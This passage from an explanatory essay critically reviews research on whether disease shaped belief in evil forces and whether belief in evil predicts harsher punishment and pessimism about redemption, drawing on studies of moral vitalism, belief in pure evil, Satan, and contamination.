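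A bigger difficulty is that the analysis works nearly as well with moral vitalism and conservative values in the reverse order. When the researchers made conservative values the middle step between disease and moral vitalism, the indirect effect was .238 and also statistically reliable. They prefer their original order because the reverse model left some of the link between disease and moral vitalism unexplained. With only 28 countries, that is weak evidence that moral vitalism came before conservative values.

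The researchers also expected a history of disease to go with a "group-binding" morality, one that stresses loyalty, authority and purity, but the link was not reliable (B = .114). They still calculated an indirect effect through moral vitalism, arguing that mediation doesn't require an overall link. Many statisticians would accept this method, but there was no reliable overall link for moral vitalism to explain. With the belief held constant, students in countries with more disease put slightly less weight on the group. When a referee asked why the paper still treated this morality as a defence against disease, the researchers cited an earlier study, which they had failed to replicate.

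### Poverty, inequality and neighbours

Countries with a lot of disease in their past tend to differ from others in many ways, so the researchers controlled for four national characteristics, one at a time. The table gives the p-value for disease in each analysis. This is the probability of finding a link at least that strong if there were none. By convention, researchers call a result reliable when p is below .05.

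| National characteristic held constant | Belief in the devil | Moral vitalism |
|---|---|---|
| None | .011 | .002 |
| Corruption | .022 | .003 |
| Democracy | .012 | .057 |
| Peacefulness | .086 | .003 |
| Human development | .094 | .062 |
| All four | above .05 | below .01 |

Controlling for human development, which combines income, education and life expectancy, makes both results narrowly miss the conventional threshold for statistical significance. That doesn't show that development is the true cause, because development didn't reliably predict either belief. Controlling for it may also be a mistake. If disease kept a country poor and shortened lives there, doing so removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for.

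With all four characteristics included, neither disease nor any other national characteristic reliably predicted belief in the devil. Disease still predicted moral vitalism, and more strongly than the others did. But that model has five national predictors for 28 countries, and its other results are odd. Moral vitalism was higher in less democratic countries and also in less corrupt ones, although democracy and clean government usually go together. When closely related measures have opposite associations with the same outcome, the estimates are probably unstable.

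Controlling for income inequality weakens the evidence more, but *Explaining illness with evil* leaves it out. In the referees' correspondence, which the journal published, one referee suggested this control. Bastian reported that with it, disease no longer reliably predicted belief in the devil or moral vitalism. He called the findings hard to interpret because inequality figures were missing for many countries and because inequality and disease were so closely related (r = .71 or .72 in the student survey).

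He had a point. With World Bank figures, the estimate for moral vitalism barely changed (from .379 to .355), though it became less certain, as expected with fewer countries. But with OECD figures it fell to .092. Inequality wasn't a reliable predictor either, so the data can't separate moral vitalism from inequality, which readers of the paper still needed to know.

All these analyses treat each country as an independent case. In *Parasites and politics*, a critique of earlier research on pathogen stress, Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018) object mainly that countries aren't independent. Related cultures inherit many of the same customs, and neighbours share a climate and borrow from each other. Many traits also vary together for indirect reasons. Countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes, for instance, probably because both increase with wealth. Comparisons involving disease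 are especially prone to this problem because disease is so much more common in the tropics that some researchers have used latitude as a substitute for it.

Bromham and colleagues reanalysed data on 50 countries, using an index of the same nine diseases as Studies 2 and 3. They used a family tree of the countries' main languages to estimate how closely their cultures were related, and measured the distances between the countries. Before any correction, disease predicted nearly all the traits they examined. *Pathogens and Politics* (Murray, Schaller and Suedfeld, 2013) had presented further evidence linking parasites to one of these traits, authoritarianism.

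After the correction, the historical index no longer reliably predicted authoritarianism or democracy. It still predicted religiosity and traditionalism, but no better than climate, population size or the number of bird and mammal species. So the correction weakened the evidence for pathogen stress but didn't eliminate it. The reanalysis didn't include moral vitalism.

The student survey shows why the correction matters. China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore count as four cases, but most of their people share Chinese ancestry, and their average scores all lie between 4.37 and 4.57. Japan and Indonesia also scored high on both moral vitalism and disease. Without these six samples, the correlation between disease and moral vitalism falls from .50 to about .26, which could easily be due to chance with only 22 countries left. Much of the correlation therefore depends on one part of the world,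 though leaving out a whole region is a crude test, since the theory predicts that a region with a lot of disease will have many believers.

One of the researchers' two replies is that Study 1 avoids the problem because anthropologists designed its sample of 186 societies to do so. Bromham and colleagues disagree because the Maori and the Marquesans, both in that sample, still resemble each other more than either resembles the Balinese.

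The other reply is that relatedness matters mainly for claims about how a belief began, whereas disease may only have preserved an existing belief. Even then, the statistical problem remains, because if Taiwanese students believe in moral forces because their ancestors in China did, Taiwan is not an independent case of disease preserving the belief.

### Drought, quarrels and gods

Some rival explanations also begin with misfortune but don't depend on a likeness between evil and infection. People who feel helpless may find it easier to believe in a hostile power than to accept that harm happens by chance, or they may look for an agent behind any harm that has no human culprit. If either explanation is right, a failed harvest should encourage the belief as much as an epidemic.

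*Witchcraft beliefs around the world* (Gershman, 2022) draws on Pew Research Center surveys that asked more than 140,000 people in 95 countries whether they believed in the evil eye or in people who can harm others with curses or spells. The proportion who said yes ranged from 9 per cent in Sweden to 90 per cent in Tunisia. Gershman compared these figures with countries' exposure to natural disasters, drought, disease, civil conflict and unemployment. Only drought and unemployment had a robust link with the belief.

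The finding about disease counts against the 2019 theory, but not decisively. Pew did not survey China and covered the rest of East Asia thinly, and in the student survey the link depends heavily on that region. Pew also asked about people who cast curses, which measures belief in moral forces only indirectly. The data on older societies in Study 1 don't support the idea that any hardship can produce such beliefs, since severe famine had no reliable link with belief in either witchcraft or the evil eye.

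In Gershman's data, weak institutions and mistrust predicted witchcraft belief better than disease did. The belief was more common where people trusted their neighbours less, and where the rule of law was weak, even among countries with similar incomes and levels of religiosity. He suggests that where there are no effective courts or police, the fear of being bewitched or accused of witchcraft makes people follow social norms, but that it also damages relations between neighbours. Countries where witchcraft belief was more common had more conformity and more bias towards one's own group, which the 2019 theory explains as protection against infection. If Gershman is right, fear of neighbours might explain the conformity without any role for disease.

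Study 1 gives this explanation some support as well. Witchcraft belief correlated more strongly with conflict inside the community (.50) than with disease (.32). The evil eye was more common in societies with differences in wealth, as Gershman had argued in earlier work that traces the belief to envy. With both factors in the model, wealth differences had a slightly larger weight (.26) than disease (.20). But disease kept a reliable weight alongside each of the controls, so it remains one possible cause among several.

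Religion could be the real link between disease and moral vitalism. Epidemics might make people turn to powerful gods who punish the wicked, and a belief in evil forces might come with that religion. This would explain belief in the devil better than it explains the moral vitalism of the Chinese students, who averaged 4.57 on the scale although none said they followed a religion. A referee raised the related problem that belief in kindly gods is also stronger where disease was common. Bastian answered that good forces may comfort people while evil forces explain their illnesses. The Moral Vitalism Scale can't be used to test this, because its statements mention good and evil together.

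Finally, people may inherit the belief. Bastian, Vauclair and colleagues accept that inheritance is part of the reason it survives, but it could explain more than they allow. A church or a conquering army can spread a belief for reasons unrelated to health. Still, inheritance alone poorly explains sharp differences between neighbouring countries. Gershman told Newsweek that 80 per cent of people in Tanzania believe in witchcraft, compared with 24 per cent in Kenya. A shared tropical climate doesn't explain that gap either.

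### Diseases that people don't catch from each other

Most of the diseases in the index don't pass directly from one person to another, which is a problem for the theory that better statistics would not fix. Mosquitoes spread malaria, dengue and filariasis, sandflies spread leishmaniasis, and people catch schistosomiasis from infested water. Someone who shuns a neighbour with malaria because he seems possessed therefore gains very little protection. Of the nine diseases in Studies 2 and 3, only tuberculosis and leprosy normally spread directly from person to person, although the lice that carry typhus can also move between people.

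The researchers might answer that people couldn't tell these diseases apart, and that avoiding all sick people was sensible if a few of them were infectious. If so, the belief should still be strongest where directly contagious diseases were common. An index that separated these from diseases spread by insects and water would test this. If contagious diseases predicted moral vitalism and malaria did not, that would be strong evidence that the belief works as a theory of infection. If malaria predicted it just as well, helplessness or a shared climate would be the better explanation.

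None of the three studies measured whether believers caught fewer diseases. The referee who asked about inequality also pointed out that disgust protects people and other animals without any theory. Moral vitalism might even do harm. The researchers note that many societies treat the sick instead of shunning them, and that healers often try to act on the evil inside a patient. A family that gathers around a man with plague to drive out the evil runs a serious risk of infection. Such practices also weaken the researchers' argument that causation can run only from disease to belief, which relies on the claim that belief in evil is unlikely to have increased disease.

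The Covid-19 pandemic would be a weak test of the theory, which is about people who had never heard of viruses. A rise in scores in badly hit places would be interesting, but it could also come from fear or isolation. If scores stayed the same, the researchers could say that people now use germ theory, rather than evil forces, to explain disease.

A more informative study would compare the grandchildren of people who moved to the same city from high-disease and low-disease regions. If the belief is inherited, the two groups should still differ after two generations in the same surroundings. To show that disease had shaped what they inherited, researchers would need families from neighbouring districts with the same language and religion, where one district had a long history of contagious disease and the other had escaped it.

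Correcting the existing results for relatedness would take much less work. The data for *Explaining illness with evil* are in a public archive, and Bromham and colleagues published a method that needs only the distances between countries and a family tree of their languages. If the correction removed the link between disease and moral vitalism, the theory would have little left to explain. If the link remained, the evidence for it would at least rest on more than a few regional clusters, though the rival explanations would still be open.

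## Whether belief in evil makes people punish more

People who use a belief in evil to decide whom to avoid may also use it to decide what should happen to a criminal. In the earlier example, a quiet man stabs a stranger on a bus after forty harmless years. This time the stranger dies, and two jurors who both believe an evil force seized the man have to recommend a sentence.

If somebody had grabbed the man's arm and driven the knife in with it, nobody would call him a murderer, and the older juror thinks evil did much the same thing from the inside. She therefore thinks he deserves a lighter sentence than a man who had planned the killing. The younger juror wants him locked up for good because he could kill again, whether the force is still in him or has left him corrupt. She can want this without thinking he deserves it, just as a health officer can quarantine someone who caught a disease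 through no fault of his own.

Their answers may also depend on how the force entered the man. If he had been holding séances for months, even the older juror might blame him, as courts blame a drunk driver who had little control of the car but chose to drink. Bastian and colleagues found that moral vitalists who had just recalled a sexual sin were more interested in learning to control their thoughts. Someone who thinks people should guard their own minds may be less forgiving of a man who failed to guard his.

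Research on how people explain crime doesn't settle which juror is more typical. Park, in *Not That Important Why You Did It*, summarises earlier findings that people blame an offender more when they trace the crime to his traits or other internal states than to his situation. According to O'Toole and Sahar (2014), in *The Effects of Attributions for Crime on Attitudes Toward Prison Reform*, people also tend to favour severe and retributive punishment when they see the cause as stable and within the offender's control. An evil force should make the punishment lighter because it starts outside the offender and he may be unable to control it, but heavier because it ends up inside him and may stay there.

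The two effects could even cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score one standard deviation higher on moral vitalism lowers blame by .30 and raises perceived danger by .40, and that each of these changes the sentence by half as much. The total change in the sentence is then

(−.30 × .50) + (.40 × .50) = .05

If belief in evil changed people's judgements of blame and danger in ways that offset each other, researchers who asked only about the length of the sentence would find almost no effect. They would have to ask about blame and danger separately.

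### A killer in black

Most experiments on punishment measure belief in pure evil instead of moral vitalism. For someone who believes in evil people, an offender's blame and dangerousness are usually both reasons to punish, because a man who kills for pleasure deserves punishment and is likely to kill again.

In *Demons are everywhere* (2015), Webster and Saucier examined how people punish a killer who fits the stereotype of evil and one who doesn't. Participants read about a local murder in an article presented as a real *Kansas City Star* story. Smithsonian Magazine's *Support for the Death Penalty May Be Linked to Belief* reports that in one version the killer was interested in the occult, dressed all in black and taunted children. In the other he liked camping and focused on his family. He confessed in both. Participants then rated how wicked, evil and threatening they thought he was,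 as a measure of demonization, and how strongly they wanted retribution. They also said how long he should spend in jail, whether he should be eligible for parole and whether they would support his execution.

The man in black received harsher punishments, which the researchers attributed to demonization and not to stronger feelings of retribution. People with a stronger belief in pure evil punished both killers more harshly, and both demonization and retribution helped explain this link. The belief also predicted demonization and punishment more strongly than the difference between the two articles did. Webster and Saucier conclude that some people demonize criminals whether or not the criminals look demonic.

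The link between belief in pure evil and demonization is less informative than it sounds, because a confessed murderer is an obvious example for anyone who has already agreed that some people are pure evil. The measure of demonization also combines wickedness with threat, so the results can't show whether participants wanted the killer in black to suffer or just wanted him kept away from the public. The comparison of effect sizes also depends on how evil the articles made the killer seem, and a killer who laughed as he described the murder would probably have made more difference than one dressed in black.

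Webster and Saucier used the killer's interest in the occult to make him look like an evil person, but a moral vitalist could see it as the way an evil force got into him. Some of the extra punishment may therefore have come from people who thought he had invited that force in. The experiment didn't measure belief in such forces, so its results can't separate these people from those who thought he was born evil.

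### The smile and the tumour

Webster, Vasturia and Saucier (2021), in *Demons with guns*, studied why believers in pure evil punish more. Their 302 American participants read one of four versions of a *USA Today* article about a shooting at a mall. Reynolds (2021), in *People who believe in pure evil support harsher punishments*, describes how the versions differed. In two, the gunman had a brain tumour, and an invented neuroscientist explained how it could have affected his behaviour. In the other two, his brain scan was normal. The versions also differed in whether he had enjoyed the shooting and looked smug, or seemed distressed by what he had done. The tumour is probably the closest thing in these experiments to an evil force, because it invades a man who didn't choose it and may change how he behaves.

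Participants wrote down why they thought he did it. They rated how much his personality and his environment had caused the shooting, whether he was in control, and how much he was to blame. They also rated statements such as "The perpetrator is emotionless", which measure dehumanization, or seeing someone as less than fully human. After recommending punishments ranging from community service to death, they completed the scale for belief in pure evil.

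People who read about the tumour held the gunman less liable, demonized him less and recommended less punishment. This supports the older juror's reasoning, since an invader in the brain did reduce blame. People judged the smug gunman more harshly than the distressed one on all three measures. Those with a stronger belief in pure evil held the gunman more liable, dehumanized him more and felt more retributive, and these three responses statistically accounted for their harsher punishments. They also preferred to read opinion pieces that portrayed him as evil.

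Reynolds says that believers in pure evil supported harsh punishment with or without the tumour, and takes this to mean that such facts generally don't influence them. The result doesn't show this. Suppose sceptics cut the sentence from 20 years to 15 when they hear about the tumour, and believers cut it from 30 to 25. The believers are harsher in both cases, but they reduce the sentence by the same five years. To show that the tumour doesn't influence believers, the researchers would need to find that it makes less difference to them than to sceptics.

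The study also can't establish that the belief causes harshness, as Webster's team acknowledges, although Webster told PsyPost that the belief "puts blinders onto people's thinking". Participants filled in the scale after recommending a punishment, so someone who had just asked for an execution had a reason to agree that some people are pure evil. Reynolds reports that the team also says people may adopt the belief to justify an existing desire for retribution.

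A poster at a psychology conference in May 2026 offers some preliminary evidence that the pattern extends to other cases. In *How Belief In Pure Evil Relates to Perceptions and Punishment* (Webster, 2026), 197 students judged a mass shooter who was either a devout Christian or a devout Muslim. Those who believed more in pure evil punished him more, and dehumanization and retribution again accounted for the link. His religion made no difference to this, which is evidence against prejudice as an explanation for part of the harshness, since belief in pure evil goes with slightly more prejudice against Muslims. But the abstract gives no effect sizes, and the sample, which was 58 per cent Christian, may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

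Webster took part in all three studies, and in an earlier one on gun violence that he developed with Dominic Vasturia, then an undergraduate, according to *How belief in pure evil relates to perceptions and punishments* (2017). Pocknell, who was not part of this group, ran another test in *Belief in Pure Evil as a Trait Predictor of Harsh Judgments* (2020). She showed 511 Americans a video of a crime and told them that the perpetrator was either a first-time or a repeat offender. Those who believed more in pure evil were more condemning when he had been arrested before. Pocknell describes her subject as the belief that good and evil are active forces, which is almost the definition of moral vitalism, but she measures belief in evil persons, so her results belong with Webster's.

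### Worse than very wrong

People may punish evil more only because "evil" is a stronger word for "wrong" and they punish worse crimes more. Wheat and Goodwin tested this in the preregistered study that also compared evil acts with evil persons. Each student read descriptions of 15 crimes, drawn at random from a set of 20. For each one, they recommended a punishment, then on a new page rated how wrong and evil the act was and how blameworthy, immoral and evil the person was.

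The table shows how much the recommended punishment rose with each extra point on a rating. Wheat and Goodwin put the two ratings of the act in one model and the three ratings of the person in another, so each figure is adjusted for the other ratings in its model. An asterisk marks a statistically reliable result.

| Rating (0 to 6) | Severity (0 to 6) | Prison sentence (1 to 13) | Support for execution (0 to 6) |
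|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | .27* | .29* | .03 |
| Evil of the act | .27* | .38* | .06* |
| Blame | .15* | .08* | .02 |
| Immorality of the person | .22* | .29* | .05* |
| Evil of the person | .19* | .38* | .09* |

How evil a crime seems evidently helps predict how severely people would punish it, beyond how wrong it seems. Wrongness alone accounted for 58 per cent of the differences in severity of punishment between crimes, while wrongness and evil together accounted for 72 per cent. When the researchers analysed each crime separately, the evil of the act predicted severity for 19 of the 20 crimes and support for execution for 12.

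These results improve on the earlier ones because Wheat and Goodwin compared each student's ratings of one crime with the same student's ratings of other crimes. The link therefore can't come from some students being harsher than others or giving high ratings to everything. The study also avoids the pure-evil scale's overlap with questions about punishment.

Rating a criminal "extremely evil" rather than "not at all evil" adds only about half a point to support for executing him (6 × .09 = .54). The figure would probably be larger for murders alone, since hardly anyone supports execution for minor crimes, however evil they think the criminal is. But half a point is far too small an effect to suggest that people who call a criminal evil thereby decide that he should die.

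The students chose a sentence before they rated evil, so they may have picked a rating to fit the sentence, rather than punished the criminals because they thought them evil. Wheat and Goodwin think this unlikely, because working out a punishment takes more thought than seeing that something is evil. They also argue that a general feeling of revulsion should have raised all the ratings equally, whereas only evil predicted support for execution once wrongness was held constant. That argument is reasonable, though revulsion could affect ratings of "evil" more than ratings of a less emotional word like "wrong".

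Religious students linked evil to severity and to execution slightly less than other students did. Wheat and Goodwin find this surprising, given the word's religious associations. One possible explanation is that students who think the devil plays a part in evil acts blame the person who commits them a little less. But the difference was tiny, and religious students may also have heard more sermons about mercy.

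Experiments by Gromet and colleagues, described by Wheat and Goodwin, give less support to the explanation based on danger. Participants read about murderers who did or did not take pleasure in the killing, and they supported execution more for those who did. Their ratings of how evil the murderer was helped explain this difference, even after accounting for how likely they thought he was to offend again. Judging a man evil therefore seems to involve more than predicting what he will do. However, this judgement was about murderers who enjoyed killing, unlike the man on the bus.

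### Less than human and more to blame

*The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (Bastian, Denson and Haslam, 2013) found that people blame criminals more when they see them as less than human. A possessed man may also seem less than human, like a puppet or an animal, although one might expect people to blame him less for that reason, as they blame a dog less than its owner. The study did not measure moral vitalism, which later work led by Brock Bastian introduced, or any other belief about evil.

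In the second of their three studies, 120 Americans read about a violent criminal, a white-collar criminal or a child molester and rated their own anger, disgust and contempt, which the researchers combined into a measure of outrage. They also rated eight statements about the offender's humanity, such as whether he "lacked self-restraint, like an animal" or was cold and mechanical like a robot. Those who dehumanized him more also blamed him more (r = .24 with the type of crime held constant). In a regression that included both judgements, each predicted how harsh a sentence participants wanted.

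The third study had 156 American participants and used four violent crimes, from threatening people to killing them. The table gives the regression weights from both studies, controlling for the type or severity of the crime.

| | Years in jail | Harshness of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, study 2 | .30* | .09 |
| Dehumanization, study 2 | .22* | .28* |
| Outrage, study 3 | .24* | .22* |
| Dehumanization, study 3 | .22* | .44* |

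The links between dehumanization and punishment remained when the researchers controlled for how much participants liked the offender, so general dislike probably doesn't fully explain them. Dehumanization partly explained why people wanted harsher sentences for more harmful crimes, but it did not explain the number of years they chose.

These findings suggest that people who dehumanize a defendant they believe is possessed might blame him more, even if he seems inhuman to them because they think he couldn't control himself. But only one of the eight statements mentions self-restraint, and the overall score may not show how answers to that one relate to blame. People may blame a man more if he seems cold and robotic but less if he seems overpowered by something.

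Blame may also affect the sentence less than the older juror supposes. Participants blamed the white-collar criminal almost as much as the child molester (6.59 and 6.71 out of 7), but gave him about 8 years in jail on average, compared with 28 for the child molester. With the type of crime held constant, blame did not reliably correlate with the number of years. This could be partly a ceiling effect, because nearly everyone gave high blame ratings, which left little variation to correlate with the sentences. A story in which the criminal is possessed would be a better test because it might lower the blame ratings.

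### Could he have done otherwise?

Psychologists have studied much more directly how belief in free will affects blame and punishment. In *Exploring Free Will Beliefs and Attitudes Towards Punishment*, Solum, Stephenson and colleagues (2026) asked 328 people in Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom about a healthcare worker who murdered an elderly man in his care after an argument over a card game. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how severely he should be punished. They then answered questions about whether people make free choices and could have acted otherwise, whether earlier causes determine what people do, and whether the mind or soul is separate from the body.

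People who scored ten points higher on the free-will scale wanted a punishment about .4 of a point more severe, while those who scored ten points higher on determinism wanted one about .3 of a point less severe. The determinism result supports the older juror, at least if people treat an evil force as one more cause that a man didn't choose. Belief in a separate soul, which possession usually seems to require, was not reliably linked to severity.

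Together the three beliefs accounted for about 9 per cent of the variance in severity. The free-will result alone corresponds to a correlation of about .24 with the other two held constant. In Webster and Saucier's first study, belief in pure evil correlated .32 with support for the death penalty, which is about 10 per cent shared variance. About nine-tenths of the variance is therefore unexplained in both cases. Belief in evil people appears to matter roughly as much as beliefs about free will, and possibly a little more, but the comparison is only approximate. One team asked Europeans about a single murder and the other asked American students about a policy, and the pure-evil scale includes statements about punishment, which raise its correlation somewhat.

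Solum and colleagues also asked what should happen to the murderer after he had completed a rehabilitation programme that worked perfectly, a question that would be useful for studying possession. He was no longer dangerous, so anyone who wanted more punishment probably thought he deserved it, or wanted to deter others. Each extra point of belief in free will multiplied the odds of choosing the maximum punishment over immediate release by about 1.25. Belief in determinism made no reliable difference to that choice.

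### From evil people to Satan

Studies of "belief in evil" don't always make clear what kind of evil they mean. Campbell and Vollhardt (2014), in *Fighting the good fight*, developed a measure of belief in evil and used it in four surveys. Higher scorers were more likely to support violent policies and less likely to support nonviolent ones. In most of the surveys, this was partly because they believed in "redemptive violence", using violence to rid the world of evil. Pacific Standard's *Should We Bomb Syria?* reports that the results held regardless of people's politics or religion. Violence against an enemy differs from punishing a criminal, but someone can justify both by saying that evil must be destroyed.

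Campbell and Vollhardt describe their measure as belief in evil "in people and groups". Silver, Shi and Hickert used the same measure in a survey of 1,162 American adults for *Stigmatizing ‘evildoers’* (2025), but they call it belief in evil forces. According to the paper's notes, three of the measure's five statements have the form "There are … in this world that are evil", with a different word in the gap each time. A person can agree with these statements because he thinks some people are vicious. The study is therefore weaker evidence about belief in evil forces than the paper's wording suggests, though it is good evidence that the link with punishment extends beyond students.

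In that survey, people who believed more strongly in evil were more supportive of punitive policies. The regression coefficient was .25, and it fell to .19 when the researchers added stigmatizing attitudes towards people who commit crimes to the regression. Stigma therefore accounted for about a quarter of the link. Demonization played a similar role in the experiments, but stigma here concerns criminals in general. The measure of support for punitive policies had few questions and somewhat low reliability, so the true link may be a little stronger.

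Surveys about Satan come closer to measuring belief in evil as a force, because Satan has aims, exists apart from the people he tempts, and in many traditions can possess them. In *Hell to Pay*, Baker and Booth (2016) found, in a national sample of Americans, that people who believed in the existence and power of Satan and hell were considerably more punitive, both in general and on the death penalty. People who went to services, prayed and read scripture more often were less punitive. Fundamentalism, a literal reading of scripture and people's images of God no longer predicted punitiveness once the researchers controlled for belief in evil.

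That pattern makes it hard to argue that belief in Satan is only a sign of being very religious. If it were, people who went to church more should also have been more punitive, but they were less so. The pattern also fits the younger juror better than the older one. If most believers thought Satan relieved criminals of blame, and cared mainly about blame, they should have been more lenient.

But people who believe in hell already think that God makes the wicked suffer, forever in many versions of the belief, and may see a long prison sentence as a mild form of the same justice. The link could come from this belief about what the wicked deserve, and have little to do with believing that an evil force acts on people. If so, belief in hell should predict support for the death penalty better than belief in Satan does when the two are analysed separately.

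The same difficulty affects *Flowing Across with Demonic Hate* (Martinez, Tom and Baker, 2022), which added belief in the devil, hell and demons into one measure. The data came from a 2014 national survey with 1,572 responses. Ellwood (2022), in *New psychology research links belief in supernatural evil*, reports that this measure was the strongest predictor in the study's model of wanting to restrict immigration, ahead of party and education. Only age better predicted views on border control spending. Baker told Ellwood that supernatural evil is "a shortcut to social demonization".

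Immigrants have not been convicted of anything, so people should have little reason to ask what they deserve. Wanting to keep them out seems closer to the younger juror's wish to remove a danger, or to a fear of contamination, but the survey didn't ask why people wanted tighter borders. *The Flesh and the Devil* (2020) reports that similar beliefs also predict disapproval of abortion, homosexuality, premarital sex and pornography, with other aspects of religion held constant. People who believe in supernatural evil may condemn more things, for reasons they learned along with the belief. All of this evidence comes from the United States, where most people who talk about the devil mean the Christian one, and moral vitalists in Japan may have something very different in mind.

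### What should happen to a possessed man

As of October 2026, no known study relates the Moral Vitalism Scale to punishment or to blame of a possessed person. The five studies by Bastian and colleagues measured neither. The closest result is that moral vitalists expected John's character to get worse after he sold his soul for ten dollars. That gives them a reason to be wary of him, but it doesn't show whether they would hold him responsible for what he did next.

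The results for belief in pure evil can't fill the gap, even though that belief and moral vitalism correlate at .61. Suppose belief in forces has no connection of its own with punishment. Many people who hold it also believe in evil persons, so moral vitalism would still correlate with support for the death penalty at about

.61 × .32 = .20

A researcher who found that correlation might report that moral vitalists are punitive, when the whole link came from belief in evil persons. She would need to measure both beliefs and use the regression formula for two predictors. If the correlation were .32, the same as for belief in pure evil, the regression weight for moral vitalism would be about .20. If it were .10, the weight would be (.10 − .20) / (1 − .37), or about −.15. In that case, among people who believed equally in evil persons, those who believed more in forces would be more lenient,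 even though moral vitalists as a whole were slightly more punitive than average.

An experiment on possession could vary how the force entered the man on the bus. Some participants would read that it seized him without warning, and others that he had summoned it. They would rate his blame and his danger separately, then answer a version of the question Solum and colleagues asked, in which the force has left him for good and its effects are gone. If it had seized him without warning, both jurors should now be willing to let him go, the older because he was never to blame and the younger because he is no longer dangerous. A juror who still wanted thirty years would have to think that he deserved them anyway, or that the killing had been his own act.

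## Whether people think evildoers can be redeemed

Both jurors would release the man on the bus once they believed the force had left him permanently. If an evil force can enter a person, it can presumably leave, and a priest or a good friend might drive it out. If the man is evil by nature, there is nothing to drive out, and a parole board can only wait until he is too old to attack anyone. People who call him evil because of the harm he did should care about what he has done since, such as whether he is sorry and has tried to help the victim's family.

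In practice, the beliefs may be harder to separate. Someone corrupted from outside may stay corrupted, which is compatible with the myth of pure evil. Marcel Mauss summed up the law of contagion as "once in contact, always in contact", and a moral vitalist who thinks evil is contagious may expect a corrupted person to stay that way for life. The harm account has a different difficulty, because nobody can repair a killing. Remorse would have to matter a great deal, as it does for Govrin, who lists its absence among the four signs of evil.

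Students who believe in pure evil tend to oppose rehabilitation, and Wheat and Goodwin found similar pessimism about particular criminals whom students saw as more evil. Students rated whether each criminal could be rehabilitated so that he was no longer inclined to break the law, from 0 (definitely no) to 6 (definitely yes). With blame and immorality held constant, each extra point on the scale for how evil the person was went with a rehabilitation rating .22 points lower. Across the whole evil scale, the difference is about 1.3 points, well over twice the corresponding figure for execution.

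Blame had practically no relation to hope of reform (.02). When Wheat and Goodwin analysed the evil of the act and the evil of the person together, the evil of the person predicted lower hope much more strongly (−.26 against −.05). Both results fit the character account, since they suggest that students were judging what the man was like and not what he deserved. The pattern was less consistent when the researchers analysed each crime separately. The evil of the person predicted hope of reform for only 7 of the 20 crimes, though with about 180 students rating each one, the researchers could easily have missed a modest link.

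Even so, some of the pessimists may have thought the devil had possessed the criminal. Wheat and Goodwin mention writers who think the label "evil" marks someone as beyond redemption. If people assume the same about the possessed, they would see no more hope for a possessed criminal than for one who is bad by nature.

### Mother Teresa wears the sweater

Researchers know less about how people would cleanse an evil person than about how they would cleanse a sweater that person had touched. Nemeroff and Rozin reasoned that the treatments people think remove a contamination show what they think the contamination is. If people would wear the sweater after it was boiled, for example, they were probably worried about germs. In a 1994 study, which they summarise in a chapter of Rosengren, Johnson and Harris's *Imagining the Impossible* (2000), they asked 36 people to imagine a sweater that had touched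 an evil person, an enemy, a lover, someone with hepatitis or AIDS, or dog faeces, among other sources. Participants then rated how they would feel about wearing it after different treatments.

Some treatments were physical, such as sterilising the sweater. Others were symbolic, such as gashing or unravelling it. In the one "spiritual" treatment, Mother Teresa would wear Hitler's sweater so that her essence cancelled his. Average ratings suggested that people thought of contamination from illness and faeces as a physical residue, and washing worked well against it. Washing did much less for a sweater that an enemy or an evil person had worn. Contact with someone of the opposite moral character worked best, though nothing removed the taint easily. According to *Contamination without contact*, even burning the sweater did not completely remove the aversion.

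The Mother Teresa result fits moral vitalism, because people who think of good and evil as opposed forces should expect one to drive out the other. But people may be responding to her own goodness and Hitler's own evil rather than to general forces. Her contact with the sweater might also change what it brings to mind or what wearing it would mean. Nemeroff and Rozin tested those two explanations alongside a spiritual essence, and all three fitted the ratings for people better than the physical explanations did. The study therefore shows that the taint isn't dirt, but provides little evidence about what it is.

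About two-thirds of the 36 participants followed the average pattern. About six treated even illness as something spiritual, and about six others treated even evil as something physical.

Contact with good people generally has a weaker effect than contact with bad people. In related studies, nearly everyone disliked objects that a bad person had touched, but only about a third felt that a good person's touch improved an object. The most effective remedy for evil, contact with a good person, is therefore something that most people hardly respond to in other circumstances. Time helps even less. When participants rated a washed sweater that someone with AIDS had worn, 92 per cent of the aversion they felt after one day remained after a year. Nemeroff and Rozin think AIDS combines infection and moral disapproval in people's minds, so the figure may not hold for a murderer's sweater, but it suggests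 that ten quiet years in prison might do little to make a murderer seem clean.

### Clean hands

Psychologists have tested whether washing relieves guilt. *Washing the guilt away* cites three papers in which people often felt less guilty after washing their hands, and proposes that watching somebody else wash might also help a little. If washing does relieve guilt, then on the harm account it could make redemption less likely, because a wrongdoer who feels clean has less reason to make amends.

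Schnall, Benton and Harvey reported in 2008, from two experiments, that feeling clean makes people more lenient towards others. In one, 40 people unscrambled sentences, some of which contained words about cleanliness. In the other, 43 people watched a disgusting film clip, and some then washed their hands. Those who had seen the cleanliness words or washed their hands judged actions such as putting false information on a résumé less severely. *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?* reports that a second team repeated both experiments, with 208 and 126 people, and found no support for the effect.

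Researchers would call a difference between two groups reliable if it were at least about .64 of a standard deviation with 20 people in each group, or about .27 with 104 in each. The first team could therefore detect only a large effect, which the second team should also have seen if it existed.

*Confounds in “Failed” Replications* defends the original work on the grounds that the replication left less room for the groups to differ, since 41 per cent of its answers were at "extremely wrong", compared with 28 per cent in the original. *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?* offers another explanation, that the effect depends on how much effort participants put into their answers. Either could be right, but an effect that varies with the stories used and the effort participants make is too fragile to support claims about how people judge murderers.

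The effects of washing also appear to extend well beyond morality. *Hand Washing Induces a Clean Slate Effect in Moral Judgments* describes experiments in which washing removed the influence of bad luck, good luck and past decisions. In another experiment, people who washed after failing at anagrams became more optimistic but then did worse. These findings fit a general sense of starting afresh better than they fit moral contagion, because if washing removes good luck along with guilt, it probably isn't removing evil.

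### Exorcism and penance

Many religions have ways of removing evil, and the remedy depends partly on where people think the evil is. Catholics use exorcism against an evil force, and the exorcist commands a demon to leave the person it possesses. A wrongdoer who is sorry can confess in the sacrament of penance, where a priest absolves him and gives him something to do to make amends. In both cases the church regards the person as redeemable, so it can teach its members both to fear the devil and to expect sinners to reform.

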